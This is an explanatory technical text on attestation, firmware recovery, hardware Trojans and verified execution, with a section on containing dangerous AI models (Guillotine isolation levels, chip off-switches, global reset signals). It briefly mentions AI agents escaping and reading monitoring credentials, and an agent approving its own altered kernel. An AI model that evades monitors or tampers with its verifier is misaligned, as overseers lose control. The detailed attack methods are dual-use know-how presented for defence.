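*F* is a one-way function, so a layer that knows *k₂* can't compute *k₁* or *S* from it. The read-only code locks *S* until the next restart, and each layer erases its own secret before it hands over control. Each layer uses its secret to generate a key pair, and signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and measurement. The verifier can follow these certificates back to the manufacturer's certificate.

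If malware changes *L₁*, the chip derives a different *k₁*, and the secrets and keys derived from it change too. The altered machine can't sign as the unaltered one or decrypt data locked with the old keys. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so the owner must transfer locked data to the new ones. This change is useful if a flaw in *L₂* leaks *k₂*. Once the owner installs a corrected *L₂*, the chip derives a new secret that the attacker doesn't have, and verifiers can stop accepting the old one.

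The scheme depends on *S*. AMD's keys for SEV-SNP reports similarly depend on a secret in the chip and on the chip's firmware version. The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* took over the chip's security processor and then read the root secret from the fuses. With that secret, an attacker can calculate the key for any firmware version and so "prove" an update that the machine never received.

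### What a valid report leaves open

A report identifies code but doesn't measure its quality, so a kernel with an undiscovered flaw still matches the approved measurement. Once somebody finds the flaw, the verifier's owner can remove that version from the approved list, and the change takes effect at the next challenge. A verifier with an up-to-date list would have detected the old boot loader that BlackLotus installed, without any change to the computer.

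The report also describes the code as it was when it started. If an attacker exploits a kernel flaw a month later, the register still holds 28, and the TPM will sign that value. Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory chips, also leave the register unchanged. Researchers are looking for ways to report these attacks too, as in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026). Until such methods mature, the verifier can require a recent restart, which forces the machine to measure everything again but doesn't fix the flaw.

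Nor does a valid signature establish that the chip which answered is inside the machine in front of you.

### The cuckoo attack

Suppose malware controls your laptop, and its author also owns an uninfected computer with a genuine TPM. When you challenge the laptop with a random number, the malware forwards the number to the other computer. That computer's TPM signs a truthful report of the computer's state, and the malware sends it to you. The signature is valid, the number is fresh and the measurements are on the approved list, so you type your password into the infected laptop. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this and named it the cuckoo attack.

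Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in formal logic and derived that the same laptop is both trusted and untrusted. The contradiction came from a single rule, that a TPM is in a computer if the computer reports that it is. Any real remedy has to replace that rule with one that requires better evidence than the computer's own report.

Disconnecting the network during the check doesn't stop malware from faking the reply. TPMs are designed to resist software attacks, not physical ones, so an attacker with physical access to a TPM can extract its private key and build it into the malware. Timing the reply doesn't work well either. In 2008, TPMs took half a second or more to sign, so relaying the request to a TPM elsewhere would have added little to the total time.

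Parno thought the strongest remedy was a special port wired directly to the TPM, but that manufacturers were unlikely to add one. The most practical choice was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case. The user enters the hash into a phone or key fob, which then accepts reports only from that chip.

A company can do this for all its machines by recording each chip's public key on delivery. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that owners run their own *endorser*, a service that vouches only for devices they own. The company's records should tie each key to one named machine, so that an infected laptop can't pass by presenting a healthy one's report. Identifying each machine reduces privacy somewhat. TPMs also offer an anonymous mode that conceals which chip signed a report, but Parno points out that this mode doesn't prevent the cuckoo attack.

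Cloud customers have a harder problem, because they never see the machine. Attested TLS is meant to combine attestation with the encrypted connection between a customer and a server. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to bind the two, and none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

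Two recent proposals add evidence about who has the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) has the hardware's operator endorse it. Both probably help against an unknown attacker with a server in a garage, but they require customers to trust the operator again, which many bought protected virtual machines to avoid.

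### Attacks through the memory modules

In 2025, researchers showed that stealing an attestation key from many cloud servers takes only a cheap circuit board, called an interposer, placed between the processor and a memory module. Such theft had previously seemed to require an expensive laboratory.

These servers encrypt their main memory, but in a weakened form. *TEE Anchor* explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory connection can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect when an attacker has replaced the latest data with an old copy.

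| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What it broke | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | One-time access to a memory module | Attestation for AMD SEV-SNP | AMD added a check |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Intel SGX memory and AMD SEV attestation, on older DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Direct access to the server | Intel SGX attestation keys, on DDR4 | Out of scope |
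| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Access to the server and control of its kernel | Intel SGX and TDX attestation keys, and secrets in SEV-SNP machines, on current DDR5 memory | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Intel TDX memory and reports, on DDR5 | Out of scope |

BadRAM, the earliest of these attacks, used a memory module that reported a false size when the server started, rather than an interposer (SecurityWeek). AMD responded by adding a start-up check that Intel's newer designs already had (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). Battering RAM, from the same KU Leuven research group and its partners, got past such defences by starting to interfere while the machine was running. The equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap costs $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Intel acknowledges that both attacks can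 be used against SGX attestation keys.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this to current servers in *TEE.fail*, using secondhand equipment to build their setup for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that was fully up to date by Intel's own rating. They also used the cuckoo attack to present a report from an Nvidia graphics processor in one computer as if it came from another. A server with several processors therefore needs a report that ties them together, not just a valid report from each.

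The DDRop attack silently discards writes to memory, so the server keeps old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it against Intel's TDX. Under the default settings, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode and read its memory. Under both the default and the stricter settings, they started their own virtual machine with software of their choice, and Intel's module issued a valid report describing it as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

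Two other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how malicious motherboard firmware could stop SEV-SNP from setting up its record of who owns each page of memory. The processor still reported success, and the attacker could then read protected memory and forge reports. AMD issued firmware updates for three processor generations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack with similar results, which the same line of research produced in September.

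These two attacks matter more to an owner who mainly fears malware, because they don't require anyone to plug in a circuit board. A gatekeeper on the boot flash helps against Fabricked by keeping a compromised operating system from replacing the motherboard firmware. It doesn't protect a cloud customer from a provider who installs the malicious firmware on purpose.

### What a stolen key is worth

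A signature proves that the signer has the private key, and the verifier infers from this that a genuine chip did the signing. That inference fails once the key has leaked. The thief can join the verifier's random number to an approved register value and sign the result on any computer. The signature check passes, and the manufacturer's certificate for the key is still valid. Chuang and colleagues did this with their stolen key and could sign any SGX or TDX report, even with no protected area running.

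Physical attacks therefore matter even to owners whose own machines are behind locked doors. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at leisure and give the key to malware anywhere in the world. If the verifier accepts every genuine chip from a manufacturer, its security is that of the worst-guarded chip. Suppose 100,000 chips qualify and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, independent of the others, that someone has stolen its key. The chance that at least one stolen key is in circulation is

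*1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.99995.*

If the verifier accepts only the 50 machines its owner has registered, the chance is about 0.005. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key only after they learn of the theft.

An attestation key's security also depends on where it is stored. The memory attacks reached keys that a program on the main processor handled in external memory. A security processor that keeps its attestation key in its own on-chip memory doesn't expose it to these attacks, although someone with a laboratory may still be able to extract it.

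### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fix. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

They have an engineering reason. Intel's earlier SGX, for ordinary PCs, used stronger memory encryption that resisted these attacks but covered at most 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues attribute its weaker encryption to this expansion. Intel told them that no microcode update could fix it. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two thorough remedies: stronger cryptography, which Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned, and memory built into the processor's package, which limits how much memory a server can have.

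Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that runs its own guarded data centre. But it conflicts with the promise that customers don't need to trust their cloud provider, because the provider's staff can reach the motherboards. The Battering RAM researchers named rogue employees, technicians, law enforcement and tampering during delivery as likely routes for an attack, according to SecurityWeek. Chuang and colleagues found the exclusion even less suitable for blockchain networks, where anyone with an acceptable report may join from any location and the operator may profit from cheating.

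Vendors sometimes go beyond their promises. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains that the company fixed one physical attack on its security processor in December 2025, while maintaining that the attack fell outside its threat model. AMD is also preparing chips with a sensor layer that detects tampering and prevents start-up, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. These are for customers such as defence contractors, and samples aren't due until the second half of 2027. Better physical protection is evidently possible for buyers who will pay for it, but cloud customers can't expect it soon.

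### Where the verifier should sit

The verifier should run on a separate machine that the attester's administrators can't change. If one AI agent maintains both a company's laptops and its verifier, the agent can add the hash of an altered kernel to the approved list, and laptops running that kernel will then pass verification. This risk is realistic, since OpenAI's escaped agents could read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Changes to the approved list should therefore require signatures from several independent people, as software updates should.

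Birkholz and colleagues add that a relying party can demand evidence from the verifier before believing its results. But at some point a person has to install the first trusted key by hand.

Some decisions can stay inside the machine. A TPM can guard the disk key, as in Inuksuk, even on a laptop without a network connection. But the TPM will still release the key to an approved version that turns out to be flawed. An outside verifier can reject that version as soon as the flaw is known, so it should control access to the network and to any secrets stored elsewhere.

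The relying party should refuse by default, as Birkholz and colleagues recommend, and grant access only after a valid result. Access should also expire, since otherwise a machine could pass once and never answer again. What to do after a failed check depends on the kind of failure:

| What the verifier finds | Possible causes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| An old version from an approved publisher | A missed or withheld update | Allow a connection to the update server and nothing else |
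| An unknown measurement | Malware, or a release missing from the approved list | Withhold keys, isolate the machine and alert a person |
| A valid report from an unregistered chip | A relay, a stolen key or a replaced circuit board | Refuse, and inspect the machine in person |
| No answer | A network fault, or malware that blocks the report | Let existing access expire |

A machine that fails the verifier's check still needs security patches, so a publisher should withhold only updates that contain secrets. Equipment that people depend on, such as an insulin pump, should keep running with the keys it already has while someone investigates the failure.

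Refusing a machine network access has no effect on malware that doesn't need the network. For this case, Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in a protected part of the machine, which forces a restart into a known good state unless fresh, favourable results keep arriving from the verifier. Such a timer also lets the verifier shut down every machine it checks. If thousands of machines fail in the same hour, the most likely cause is a new release that nobody added to the approved list, and the operator should rule that out before reinstalling the software on all of them.

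## Recovering a machine after its processor has been taken over

An outside verifier can withhold keys from a compromised machine, but the owner still has to regain control of it. Normally the owner would log in and reinstall everything, but an attacker who controls the operating system can ignore the reinstall command or falsely report that it succeeded. Somebody then has to visit the machine, which is practical for one laptop but not for 10,000 traffic sensors. To recover machines remotely, the owner needs a way to force a restart that the main processor can't block, and protected code that runs first after the restart and installs approved software.

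### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2017) and issued the final version as SP 800-193 in May 2018. The guidelines give hardware makers three duties. Protection keeps unauthorised changes out of the firmware and its settings. Detection finds the changes that happen anyway. Recovery restores sound firmware quickly and securely. NIST warns that without these measures, an attack on firmware could permanently disable a machine or force its owner to send it back to the manufacturer.

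Protection, detection and recovery depend on one another. A machine that detects altered firmware but can't repair it can only refuse to start, so malware could disable it by damaging one file. Recovery needs a clean copy of the firmware that the attacker could not reach. Chips that guard the boot flash can protect this copy, and attestation helps detect when the machine needs it.

The 2018 text still appears to be current, since NIST's list of drafts from March 2026 contains no revision. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, an open specification, builds on it. But the guideline concerns firmware, so a machine could comply with it fully and still run a compromised operating system for months.

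### A timer that only the owner can extend

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) defines dominance as a manager's ability to choose any code and force a device to run it within a limited time. This is a more demanding goal than attestation, which only lets the manager identify the software on a device. The paper's system, CIDER, achieves dominance with a special timer and a protected start-up stage.

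Many devices already have a simple watchdog timer, which restarts them after a crash, but malware can keep postponing the restart just as the genuine software does. CIDER's *authenticated watchdog timer* accepts only tickets that the manager has signed:

1. At start-up, protected code starts the timer and gives it the manager's public key. After that, software can't stop the timer or change the key until the next reset.
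2. The operating system asks the timer for a random number, *n*, and sends it to the manager with attestation evidence.
3. If the manager approves of the software, it signs a ticket containing *n* and a number of seconds, *d*.
4. The timer checks the signature and the random number, then postpones the reset by *d* seconds.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device.

A compromised operating system can deliver tickets or withhold them, but it can't forge one. Withholding them only brings the reset closer.

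After the reset, the protected code runs before anything else. If the manager no longer approves the installed software, this code gets and installs an approved image. It then closes several *latches*, hardware locks that software can close but only a reset can open. One latch hides the device's secret key, and another makes the protected code's storage read-only. Because the protected code finishes before any untrusted code starts, CIDER doesn't have to isolate them from each other at run time.

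Downloading an image requires network software, which is large and open to attack. CIDER puts this software in a separate recovery program, which is treated as no more trustworthy than the operating system. The protected code closes the latches, starts the timer and runs the recovery program, which saves the manager's signed reply and resets the device. After the reset, the protected code verifies the reply. An attacker who found a flaw in the recovery program could delay the repair by exploiting it after every reset, but couldn't permanently install anything in the protected code. Xu and colleagues suggest that the internet provider could block the attack while the device downloads a fix.

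### What the prototypes cost

The team built CIDER on three circuit boards, priced from about $15 to $240. The timer ran on a separate microcontroller, which costs less than $3 in bulk and was wired to the main board's reset pin. The table shows how much time CIDER added to each startup.

| Situation at start-up | HummingBoard Edge ($240) | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 ($35) | Nucleo-L476RG ($15) |
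|---|---|---|---|
| The device already has the manager's approval | 0.27 seconds | 0.48 seconds | 4.34 seconds |
| The device has to ask the manager | 5.44 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| The device has to install a patch | 14.6 seconds | 19.5 seconds | 30.2 seconds |

The patch in this test was only 4 kilobytes, so installing a complete operating system would take much longer. Once the devices were running, fetching a ticket every minute slowed benchmark programs by 0.28% to 0.64%. Fetching one every five minutes slowed them by at most 0.16%, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

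CIDER has about 23,000 lines of trusted code because recovery needs storage and network drivers, which designs that protect only secrets can leave out. But most of this code never handles an attacker's input. The protected code reads a block from storage and checks its signature with a formally verified library before doing anything else with it.

The lock on the storage chip should open when the main processor resets, and only then, but the wiring on both boards interfered with this. On the HummingBoard, software could remove the lock by resetting the storage chip alone, so the team added a secret unlocking code to prevent this. On the Raspberry Pi, resetting the processor left the storage locked, so they soldered on a wire to reset both together. Anyone building such a system from existing parts has to check every reset line for similar problems.

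A later system, Lazarus, puts the timer in Arm's TrustZone. This avoids the need for a separate chip, but the timer then shares a processor with the malware it is supposed to interrupt. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (Al Atiiq and Gehrmann, 2024) re-examines the promise that both systems can recover a device unconditionally. CIDER's promise holds only if the manager is secure, the hardware works as specified, and the attacker cannot block the network forever.

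The last condition may fail inside the device. The cheapest prototype connected to the internet through a Wi-Fi module that ran its own networking software. If malware could replace that software, it might stop the recovery program from reaching the manager after every reset.

### How long the attacker keeps the machine

Suppose tickets last 24 hours and malware takes over a machine on Monday. The malware keeps fetching tickets so that nobody notices. The manager issues one at 14:00 on Wednesday, detects the intrusion at 15:00 and issues no more. The timer resets the machine at 14:00 on Thursday, 23 hours after detection. If the manager had issued the last ticket just before detecting the intrusion, the attacker would have kept the machine for almost 24 hours after detection. The attacker also controls the machine until the intrusion is detected, so short tickets are of little use to an owner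 who takes months to notice one.

This limit depends on how the timer counts. In CIDER, each ticket adds to the time remaining, so malware that collected seven 24-hour tickets before detection could stay for a week unless the manager limited the total. Malware could also hold back its last ticket until the previous one had nearly expired. Both tricks fail if the timer counts from the moment it issued the random number:

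*reset time = time when the timer issued n + 24 hours.*

CIDER also lets the operating system obtain approval for the next start in advance, to avoid a delay at start-up. If an attacker already holds this approval, called a *boot ticket*, the flawed software can start once more after the reset. With a timer that begins each start at 24 hours, the attacker's limit rises to 48 hours. If the timer begins at one hour, the limit is 25 hours. Xu and colleagues accept the longer limit and recommend a shorter timer to compensate.

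Shorter tickets remove the attacker sooner, but they also make the machine less able to survive a network failure, because the timer resets it whether the manager refused a ticket or a cut cable kept one from arriving. In the table, each machine renews its ticket when half the time is left, has no boot ticket, and can't work after a reset until it reaches the manager.

| Ticket length | Attacker's maximum time after detection | Working time lost in an 8-hour outage | Working time lost in a 30-hour outage |
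|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 7 to 7.5 hours | 29 to 29.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 2 to 5 hours | 24 to 27 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | None | 6 to 18 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | None | None |

An attacker could cause such an outage for every machine at once by flooding the manager's servers with traffic. Xu and colleagues cite a Symantec finding that fewer than 1% of these attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. The figure is old, but it suggests day-long tickets are a reasonable starting point.

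A *safe mode* makes shorter tickets practical. The device keeps a second, write-protected image that runs only essential functions, with the network switched off. An elevator, for example, could still carry passengers but wouldn't send diagnostic data. The manager can also plan a restart by issuing one last, short ticket that expires at a convenient time, such as at night.

### What survives a reset

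A reset clears the main processor and its memory, and the recovery code then replaces the software in boot storage, but drives, network cards and other components have their own firmware, which these steps leave in place. NIST notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware, so malware there could remain for years. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described malware from a group it called Equation that could rewrite hard drive firmware to survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

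On servers, malware can also hide in the *management controller*. Like Intel's Management Engine, it lets administrators repair a machine over the network when the operating system won't respond, so it is the usual recovery tool in data centres. But an attacker who controls it can undo each repair. iLOBleed, malware found in 2021 in the management controllers of HP servers, blocked firmware updates while faking their installation.

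According to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a page from the firmware maker AMI, NIST's guideline also covers management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors. Each component needs its own protected start-up code, or a security processor that can reinstall its firmware. The filter on direct memory access should stop a component from writing to main memory until the machine has checked that component. If nobody can check a component's firmware independently, the safest course after a serious attack is to replace the component.

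Malware may also have copied passwords and access keys, which still work from other computers after the reset. The owner should cancel them immediately, but put new ones on the machine only after it has restarted from an approved image, since otherwise the malware can copy those too. Even then, rebuilding one machine may not end an intrusion, as OpenAI found with its escaped agents.

Restoring a backup can bring the malware back. If an attacker broke in 45 days ago and the owner keeps backups for 30 days, every available copy dates from after the break-in. The owner should reinstall programs from their publishers and use the backup only for documents and other data. The owner should check settings separately, because changes such as an extra administrator account can let the attacker in again. The owner should also keep a few much older backups where the main processor can't overwrite them.

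### Disconnecting an AI model

The machine that Mickens and colleagues propose for holding dangerous AI models, Guillotine, adds physical measures in case its software and separate processors fail. It has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the usual supervision | None |
| Probation | Supervisors restrict the model's inputs or outputs, or record more of its activity | Slower or more limited service |
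| Severed | The model loses access to all devices, but supervisors can still examine its memory | The service stops |
| Offline | All processors lose power, and network and power cables disconnect | The service stops until staff reconnect it |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables | Staff also have to replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | The loss of the installation |

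Seven administrators control the machine's isolation levels. Three can impose a stricter level, but relaxing it takes five. The supervising software can tighten the isolation but cannot relax it. It also exchanges regular signals with the administrators' console, and if either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. A broken cable between the two could therefore take a healthy machine offline.

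This voting rule makes it much harder to release a model than to stop it. If an attacker can compromise each administrator independently with probability 0.1, the chance of compromising five or more is about 0.0002, while the chance of compromising three or more is about 0.026. Three corrupt administrators could shut the system down and keep it down, because only four others would be left to vote for a restart. As described, the rule would also let three administrators destroy the installation. The two destructive levels should probably require five votes as well, since three administrators could still cut the power while the others decide.

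### Licences inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority, which returns a signed licence for a certain amount of use. When that amount is used up, the block stops performing its operation and the chip's results become useless.

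The design is mainly meant to stop thieves or unauthorised owners from using large numbers of chips, even if they can open the chips in a laboratory. They would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The design has not been built.

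Such a chip would stop computing for both an attacker and its owner once the authority withheld its licences. The blocks don't check or repair software, so the owner would still need something like CIDER to clean the machine.

Whoever controls the signing keys could disable a rival's data centres by refusing licences. A thief with the keys could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable all the chips permanently, because the matching public keys are part of the circuit. Petrie therefore recommends that several independent parties control the keys, keep backups in different places and use different keys for different batches of chips.

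Petrie would make licences last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. But a chip's remaining licence time drops to zero whenever it loses power. A data centre that had a brief power cut during a network failure couldn't restart its AI chips until somebody delivered new licences another way, such as over a satellite link or on a storage device carried by hand. Hospitals or power companies that relied on those chips would need a way to work without them.

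### A reset signal for every device

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want a reset switch in every computing device as a last resort against a superintelligent AI that has spread everywhere. The switch could be activated by a radio broadcast, an internet message, or a local component that stops receiving a regular "all OK" signal. Each device would then enter a safe mode that blocks the AI's programs and lets a cleaning process remove its stored code. They stress removing stored code because an AI could restart from files on a disk after a power cut.

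They report no prototype and list their detailed paper on the switch as unpublished. An attacker can block a reset broadcast by shielding a device's antenna. The other method activates the switch when an "all OK" signal stops, so an attacker can trigger it by jamming that signal. A one-way broadcast can't include a fresh random number from each device, so an attacker could record a genuine signal and replay it later. Signed sequence numbers would prevent this if each device stored the last number it had accepted where malware couldn't change it.

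Old devices are another obstacle. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would make the switch compulsory in all countries and allow devices without it to be destroyed in an emergency. Old memory sticks and discs could also hide a copy of the AI, so people would have to find them and either clean or destroy them.

Whoever controlled the signal could reset other countries' computers, as could anyone who stole the keys. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect users to notice no difference in safe mode, but nobody has tested this on the many kinds of devices it would affect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A false global reset could reach billions of devices, including those that technicians would need for the repair.

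## Guarding against processors compromised in design or manufacture

Resetting a machine and reinstalling its software helps only if the processor then executes that software correctly. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture, survives every reset. It can also defeat signature checks, because an altered chip that runs *Verify* can return "true" for any file.

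Many people have the opportunity to make such a change. Most chip companies send their finished layouts to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, because building their own would cost too much. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion. The paper adds that different teams around the world often handle the design stages, so a rogue engineer at any stage could interfere.

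### What researchers have built

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues altered Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.8 million logic gates, and ran Linux on the altered version using an FPGA. Their smaller change added 959 gates that detect a secret sequence of bytes. Once the sequence appears, any program can read and write all memory, including the kernel's. The team's test program found its own entry in the kernel's records and gave itself full administrator rights.

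Their larger change added 1,341 gates and a hidden operating mode. The attacker sends the computer an unsolicited network packet, which Linux reads and discards. Meanwhile, the processor copies the packet's contents into a reserved part of its cache and runs them as invisible firmware. The firmware makes the login program accept the password "letmein" for any account, and then removes itself. This attack slowed the team's benchmark programs by 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when the attacker logged in with the real password. The change took 117 lines of design code, which a dishonest engineer or an AI system that writes part of a design could easily add.

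*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that a foundry can compromise a processor without adding any gates. Transistors work because manufacturers mix traces of other elements, called dopants, into the silicon. By swapping one type of dopant for another in the right places, the foundry can permanently fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 while leaving every wire and transistor where the designer put it.

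Becker and colleagues altered the dopants in a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator's output should contain 128 unpredictable bits. After the change, the output looks just as random but depends on only 32 unpredictable bits, so an attacker who knows the values fixed by the new dopants has about 4.3 billion possibilities to try instead of 2¹²⁸. If a security processor created its private keys with this generator, the attacker could find them.

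The generator tests itself at every start by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. The attacker can pass this test by trying different fixed values in a simulation until the checksum matches, which takes about two billion attempts on average. The altered generator's output also passed NIST's standard tests of randomness.

A2, the attack that Yang and colleagues designed, needs as little as one added gate. The gate contains a small capacitor and a larger one, which store electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, the small capacitor shares its charge with the larger one and raises the larger one's voltage, *V*, by

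*C₁ × (supply voltage − V) / (C₁ + C₂),*

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the sizes of the small and large capacitors. Suppose the large one is nine times the size of the small one and the supply is 1 volt. Each switch then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after *n* switches the voltage is *1 − 0.9ⁿ*, if no charge leaks away. It passes half a volt at the seventh switch. The circuit then changes the bit that records whether the processor is running the kernel or an ordinary program, and the attacker's program gets the kernel's powers.

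The charge leaks away between switches, so occasional switching never triggers the attack. Yang and colleagues chose wires that ordinary software rarely switches but that an attacker's program can switch rapidly, for example by alternating between two kinds of division. They had a foundry make the altered processor, and the attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The added circuitry took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, and a varied set of ordinary benchmark programs never triggered the attack.

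### No confirmed case in a commercial processor

These demonstrations show that hardware Trojans are practical, but not that anyone uses them. Becker and colleagues knew of no reported case in 2013. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) lists incidents with flawed commercial and military chips, and reports that all of them turned out to be honest mistakes. In one, faulty random number generators in smart cards let researchers break 184 keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens. No confirmed Trojan in a commercial processor appears to have become public since.

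Governments have tampered with other equipment. King and colleagues recall that Russian agents modified typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow to copy what the staff typed. Few owners examine the inside of a chip, so the lack of known compromised chips is only weak evidence that none exist. For most owners, though, attackers are much more likely to exploit a firmware flaw, because doing so costs far less than corrupting a chip's design or manufacture.

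### Checking every result before it leaves the machine

One response is to let the suspect processor run but prevent incorrect results from leaving the machine. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, which places a simple chip called the Sentry between the computer and everything it communicates with. The processor, memory and attached devices are untrusted. The Sentry releases an output only if it results from the correct execution of software with an approved signature.

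1. The processor runs a signed program and sends the Sentry the result of every instruction.
2. The Sentry carries out each instruction again and compares the results.
3. The Sentry checks that data read from memory is what the program last stored there.
4. Each output waits in a buffer until everything it depends on has passed these checks.

Repeating every instruction would normally require a second processor as fast as the first. The Sentry avoids this by using the reported results to check many instructions at once. Suppose a program calculates *a = 2 + 3*, then *b = a × 4*, then *c = b − 1*, and the processor reports 5, 20 and 19. A processor has to do these steps in order, but the Sentry can check 2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20 and 20 − 1 = 19 at the same time. If the processor reports 6, 24 and 23 instead, the second and third checks still pass, but the first fails and the Sentry blocks the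 output.

The Sentry has room for only a little data, so the rest stays in the untrusted memory. When a changed block of data leaves the Sentry's cache, the Sentry raises a counter for that block and computes a tag with a secret key:

*tag = H(key, data, counter)*

When the block returns, the Sentry recomputes its tag. The processor can't make a valid tag for altered data without the key. It could still return an old block with its old tag and counter, so the Sentry also protects the counters with a tree of tags, like the tree of hashes in a transparency log. The Sentry keeps the top of the tree in its own memory, and an old counter no longer matches it.

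Zhang and colleagues simulated a 2 GHz processor with a 1 GHz Sentry. On average, programs ran 15.2% slower when the link between the two chips carried 16 gigabytes per second, and 14.2% slower at 32 gigabytes per second. The machine used 41% more energy. Ghosh (2017), in *TrustGuard*, had reported a slowdown of 8.5% for an earlier version, so the result depends considerably on what the simulation includes. The slowdown also grows with faster chips, rising to 27.9% when Zhang and colleagues doubled both clock speeds but kept the link at 16 gigabytes per second.

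The team built a version of the Sentry on an FPGA in 3,543 lines of design code. The fast open-source processors they compared it with have 15,450 to 22,827 lines, and Leon3, a simpler processor, has 7,270. The Sentry is small enough that an owner could have it formally verified, or have a trusted factory make it separately.

TrustGuard would also help with software installation. If the processor could reach boot storage only through the Sentry, a signed update program could run *Verify* on a hostile processor, and the Sentry would block any write the program had not actually approved. Neither King's hidden firmware nor A2 could bypass this check by changing results inside the processor.

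TrustGuard doesn't guarantee availability, because the processor can still stop working. The processor could also leak secrets through covert channels, for example by varying its energy use or the timing of its outputs, or through a hidden radio transmitter that bypasses the Sentry. The Sentry doesn't protect against flaws in signed software either. If an attacker exploits a bug in the signed update program by recombining the program's own instructions, the processor executes each one correctly and the Sentry lets the result through.

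Zhang and colleagues include the dopant attack on random numbers among the threats that TrustGuard addresses, but the Sentry can't check whether a random number was unpredictable by recomputing it. To guard against the attack, the Sentry would need its own generator and would have to supply random numbers to the programs.

### Requiring chips from different makers to agree

Another approach combines several untrusted chips so that no single one can cause harm. Mavroudis and colleagues did this for private keys in a system called Myst. They put 120 smart-card chips on one circuit board and divided them into groups that each share a key.

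Three chips can share a private key that none of them holds in full. Suppose each chip picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 12, 80 and 63. The private key is the remainder after dividing their sum, 155, by 97, which is 58. Someone who steals the first two numbers learns nothing about the key, because the third could be anything from 0 to 96. Real keys work the same way with much larger numbers.

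The chips can sign a message without ever combining their shares. In simplified form, chip *i* has the share *xᵢ*, picks a fresh random number *rᵢ*, and computes its part of the signature, *sᵢ = rᵢ − e·xᵢ*, where *e* is a number derived from the message. Adding the parts gives

*s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) − e·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃),*

which is what one chip with the whole key would have produced. The result is an ordinary signature, so the people who verify it don't need to know that three chips made it.

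The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group is uncompromised. If each maker's chips are compromised with probability *p*, independently of the others, a group of *k* chips from different makers is secure with probability *1 − pᵏ*. With three makers and *p* = 0.1, the probability is 0.999. Independence matters more than the number of chips, as it does with people who sign updates. Mavroudis and colleagues therefore recommend chips from different factories, which is feasible for smart cards because several of their manufacturers own factories.

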